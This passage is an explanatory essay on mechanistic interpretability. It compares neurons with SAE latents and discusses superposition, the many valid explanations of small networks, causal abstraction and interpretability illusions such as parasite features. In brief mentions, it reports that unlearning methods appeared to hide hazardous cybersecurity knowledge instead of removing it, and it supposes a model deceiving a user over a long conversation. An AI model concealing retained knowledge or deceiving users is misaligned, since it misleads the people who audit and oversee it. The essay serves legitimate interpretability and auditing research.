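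Neurons also have an advantage over SAE latents for studying what fine-tuning has changed. A fine-tuned model has the same set of neurons as the original, so researchers can compare the two versions neuron by neuron, whereas two separately trained SAEs may have quite different latents. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help an auditor find behaviours trained into a model. They also studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

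### More neurons in larger models

The finding that a model can do without 92.2% of its expert activations comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published under a pseudonym, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

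| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The limit of 2.9% is slightly stricter for a larger model, whose loss is already lower, but this can hardly explain a twentyfold increase. These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons for agreement. An agreement circuit only has to preserve the difference between two verb forms, while all other neurons stay at their average values. In this test, the model has to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, with all other neurons set to zero.

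The study also questions how typical the Goodfire result is. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, compared with 7.8% for the chosen experts alone. When all the active neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons seemed to respond to only a few different tokens when tested on just the tokens the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. It is unclear whether this applies to Goodfire's model, because its router depends much less on which token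 it receives.

The study counted neurons without trying to describe them, so it shows how much there would be to read, not whether individual neurons are readable. Even with a perfect description of each of 286,000 neurons, people would still have to work out how they produce one prediction. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even their much smaller circuits, when reasonably comprehensive, have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. Their clearest examples concern a verb's form or the name of a state capital. Explaining why a model deceives a user over a long conversation would be far harder. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

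Another objection, from *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that good results on familiar text are not enough, because interpretability matters most when a model does something new and unexpected. The post proposes tests on nonsense, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The objection is reasonable, since the apparent meaning of a coordinate in BERT changed from one dataset to the next, but it doesn't show that the neuron descriptions would fail these missing tests.

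### What is left of superposition

These results mainly weaken the claim that neurons in large language models are usually polysemantic because the models combine unrelated features arbitrarily. In the models studied, most strong activations seem to have a describable function. But superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons, so readable neurons don't rule it out.

Whether MLP blocks represent more features than they have neurons is therefore still open. Further features could lie in combinations of neurons, though Cammarata concedes that nobody knows how much these combinations matter. They could also lie in the weak activations, since removing these makes the model's performance slightly but measurably worse. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives several reasons to doubt that MLP blocks hold extra features. Superposition everywhere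 in the network would cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. A method that decomposes a model's weights has also found fewer active parts in MLP blocks than there are neurons.

But Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In Pythia-1b, about 131,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, so most of the neurons' output vectors must overlap with others. This overlap makes superposition plausible but doesn't prove it, because many neurons may add much the same thing.

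The residual stream has no neurons, so the new results don't directly replace SAEs trained on it, like the one that contained the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Neurons are a more direct alternative to the SAEs and transcoders that researchers train on MLP blocks. Neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error, and Arora and colleagues recommend that every new dictionary method include them as a baseline.

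## Can any method single out one correct explanation?

Even if researchers could read every neuron, more than one explanation of what the neurons compute together might fit the evidence. In networks small enough that researchers can check every candidate explanation, many pass the usual tests. The problem therefore extends beyond probes, attention maps and SAEs. How serious it is depends on what people want the explanation for.

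### Matching brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task with a simple, known structure, in which the model reads a string of brackets and predicts the next one. After "[(", the only closing bracket that can follow is ")", and after "[()" it is "]". A programmer would probably use a stack, a list of open brackets from which each closing bracket removes the last entry. Earlier studies had found attention heads that attended to the last bracket still open, and so seemed to work this way.

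Wen and colleagues proved that a Transformer doesn't need such heads. The proof relies on the fact that a matched pair such as "()" has no bearing on what may come later. Let u be what one matched pair adds to the attention output at the last token, and v what the rest of the string adds. If the string contains n copies of the pair, the model rescales the total to a fixed length:

(v + n · u) / ‖v + n · u‖

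If u is not zero, it dominates as n grows, and the result approaches u / ‖u‖ whatever v is. But only v indicates which bracket is still open, so a model that predicts correctly at every length needs u to be zero. This means that an opening bracket and its partner must cancel out.

Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that weights all tokens equally. In "[()", suppose that "[" adds the vector a, "(" adds b and ")" adds −b. The sum is a, which is enough for the MLP block to compute that "[" is still open. The attention map would be uniformly grey and would not show the nesting.

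Trained models also varied widely in their attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all their models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training. They measured the difference between attention patterns as the sum of squared differences between attention weights. The average was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received the tokens' positions, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Some of this variety may come from imperfect solutions, because the models did much worse on strings about 16 times as long. In a more constrained design, the average difference fell to 0.24.

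In the same paper, Wen and colleagues prove that a single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Deleting different weights from a large random Transformer can approximate either of two Transformers that compute different functions, even though any one chosen matrix is identical in both pruned versions. These results are a good reason not to explain a model from one attention map or matrix at a time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out tracing a whole circuit through a particular model.

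### Many explanations of one small network

Each of those Transformers might still have a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks that compute logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), and answer 1 if only the first is true. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true.

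| x | y | OR | AND | Only x | Only y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate steps differ but the last column is the same, so researchers can't distinguish the two methods using only a network's answers. They have to look inside the network. Méloux and colleagues did this exhaustively for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

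An exhaustive search found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. For example, suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5.

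They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, so that replacing a value had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments with networks of different sizes, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

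XOR has only four inputs, which leaves few chances to tell explanations apart. The circuit test is also lenient, because it checks whether a circuit works alone but not whether the network fails without it. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so large models trained on many tasks may have fewer per task. Still, when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one in their experiments.

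### Swapping the inner sum

The test with replaced values comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate values always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Activation patching can therefore test a specific algorithm by checking whether the network's answer after each swap matches the algorithm's.

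Suppose a network correctly computes 2 × (3 + 5) = 16, and we think it finds the inner sum, 8, before multiplying. We run it on 7 × (4 + 6), where the inner sum is 10, and copy the activations that supposedly contain the sum into the first run. If we are right, the network should now answer 2 × 10 = 20. A network that multiplies out the brackets would compute 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 5 = 10, so it would have no inner sum to swap. Replacing its 6 with the 7 × 4 = 28 from the second run would give 28 + 10 = 38. The two methods give the same answer to every normal problem but respond differently to interventions.

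We still need to know which activations to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, which learns this by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay frozen. It assumes that an intermediate value may lie along any direction, not just in particular neurons. For a single direction r of length 1, the swap is

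h′ = h + [r · (h_other − h)] r

where h is the activation vector for the original problem and h_other the one for the other problem. Everything at right angles to r stays as it was. Training adjusts r until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The final score is the percentage of swaps for which they match. A later paper, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), extended the method to the language model Alpaca and had it learn how many directions to use.

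Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network trained to detect whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether the objects are equal in each pair separately. This hypothesis matched the network perfectly when they used learned directions, but the best match they found with groups of neurons was only 73%.

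They also found a perfect match in a BERT model that decided whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the algorithm's intermediate value was whether the first word implies the second. But the swapped activations turned out to consist almost entirely of separate representations of the two words. In the arithmetic example, this would be like copying the 4 and the 6 instead of their sum. The network would still answer 20, because it could add them later. Swapping the 4 alone would reveal this, because the network would then answer 2 * (4 + 5) = 18. So even a perfect score may not show that the network has computed the intermediate value by that point.

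### Swaps that create their own effect

Distributed alignment search is trained to produce the predicted answers, so it might find a way of producing them that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can activate a dormant pathway, making a model behave as if a feature had changed.

To take an invented example, suppose that the first number in a two-number activation vector is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, though a positive value would make the model choose "are". Neither number has anything to do with how the model normally chooses the verb. Now we swap along the diagonal r = (1, 1)/√2, from a plural sentence (1, 0) into a singular one (−1, 0):

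h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · r = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model writes "are", which makes it look as if we had found the direction for plural subjects. Swapping the whole vector would have left the second number at 0 and the verb unchanged, so comparing the two swaps is a useful check for this illusion. In Pythia-1b, swapping the single direction for grammatical number had about the same effect as swapping the head's whole vector, so there was no sign of such an illusion.

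Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who use distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that a genuine feature's direction may also lie partly in a region that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses this region isn't necessarily misleading. Méloux and colleagues mention another argument from the reply, that the explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model. This is a good defence if the goal is control, but someone who wants to know how the model normally chooses a verb still needs evidence that the pathway is active in ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues had asked for such additional evidence without rejecting the method.

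Sutter, Yao and colleagues have since shown that the pathway doesn't have to be dormant. They made up a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule. But using a linear map slightly more flexible than the usual rotation, they found a direction along which swapping "man" for "woman" shifted the model towards a plural verb. The map had linked a direction that distinguishes gender to another that controls the verb.

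They call such a link a parasite feature. Another one they found, in Llama 3.1 8B, is more troubling because it matched a plausible rule, carrying the 1 when adding two-digit numbers. Swapping the supposed carry changed the tens digit as predicted, but removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model normally ignores those dimensions. But a swap that changes the answer as predicted doesn't by itself show that the model normally computes the answer that way.

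### Aligning any algorithm with any network

More flexible maps can make the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map may be any reversible function, however nonlinear, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always have different activation vectors and that every answer is reachable from some activation vector in each layer. The map can then work rather like a lookup table, sending each swap to a vector that produces the desired answer.

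The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The task was to predict the next word in texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". One experiment tested an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when their weights were still random. Hewitt and Liang had used random labels to show a similar problem with powerful probes.

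Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to an old argument in philosophy that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement far too many computations. They accept that a match under any map is a minimal kind of implementation, because it lets one control the network, but deny that every match makes a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a model really compares a price with two limits, that explanation should still work when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

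The experiments partly support this reply. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Restricting the maps to linear ones also helped, because the match then roughly followed how well the Pythia model could do the task. But the parasite features came from linear maps and worked on new sentences of the same kind, so neither a linear map nor an ordinary test set is a sufficient safeguard. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests further safeguards, such as changing several intermediate values at once, but says these reduce the problem without eliminating it.

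Sutter, Yao and colleagues also looked at where ordinary activations lie. For real subject-verb agreement, activations for singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the invented gender rule, activations for both kinds of subject were in a region where the verb didn't change, and only the intervention moved them out of it. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing in advance whether a rule is real.

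### Unique, complete and short

An explanation can fall short because other explanations also fit, because it leaves something out, or because it is too long for a person to follow. These problems are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

The XOR network has no unique explanation, because many are both complete and short. Llama's agreement circuit, with about 200 neurons, is nearly complete but hard to follow. A pruned attribution graph may be short enough to read, but it leaves out part of the behaviour.

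Better tools should make explanations more complete, though Geiger and colleagues think a perfect match with a simple algorithm is unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. How short an explanation can be may depend more on the model than on the tools. If the model uses hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict a word, any short explanation has to group them or leave most of them out. The full list of weights is complete and describes only this network, but it is what people wanted explained. Researchers can shorten it in different ways, so wanting a short explanation is one reason there are several.

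### Levels of explanation

Several explanations can all be correct if they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. In most sentences, Pythia-1b makes the verb agree with its subject. It is also true that neurons at "keys" provide the subject's number and a head in layer 13 moves most of that information to the last token. The second statement adds detail to the first. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar example from programming, in which the same training run can be described as gradient descent, as a particular variant of it, or as that variant with a certain learning rate.

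Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases. Their explanations of XOR are at the same level and disagree about which steps the network takes or where. A better description may resolve some of these conflicts. For example, "OR" and "AND" are both correct but incomplete descriptions of the neuron that adds its inputs, and "it counts the ones" covers both. But a better description can't reconcile explanations that place the same step in different neurons.

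Even then, it may not be necessary to choose one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Many philosophers of science accept several explanations for different purposes, though people tend to prefer a single coherent one. For someone who only wants to change a model's answer, any explanation that lets them do so reliably is enough.

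Having several explanations is a problem when they make the same predictions for every case tested so far but different predictions for a case that matters. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English would also refuse them in an untested language. One explanation might be that the model recognises harmful intent, and another that it recognises certain English phrases. Both could pass all the English tests, including interventions, yet make opposite predictions about the new language. To choose between them, the developer would need a test for which they predict different results, and could find one only after thinking of both explanations.
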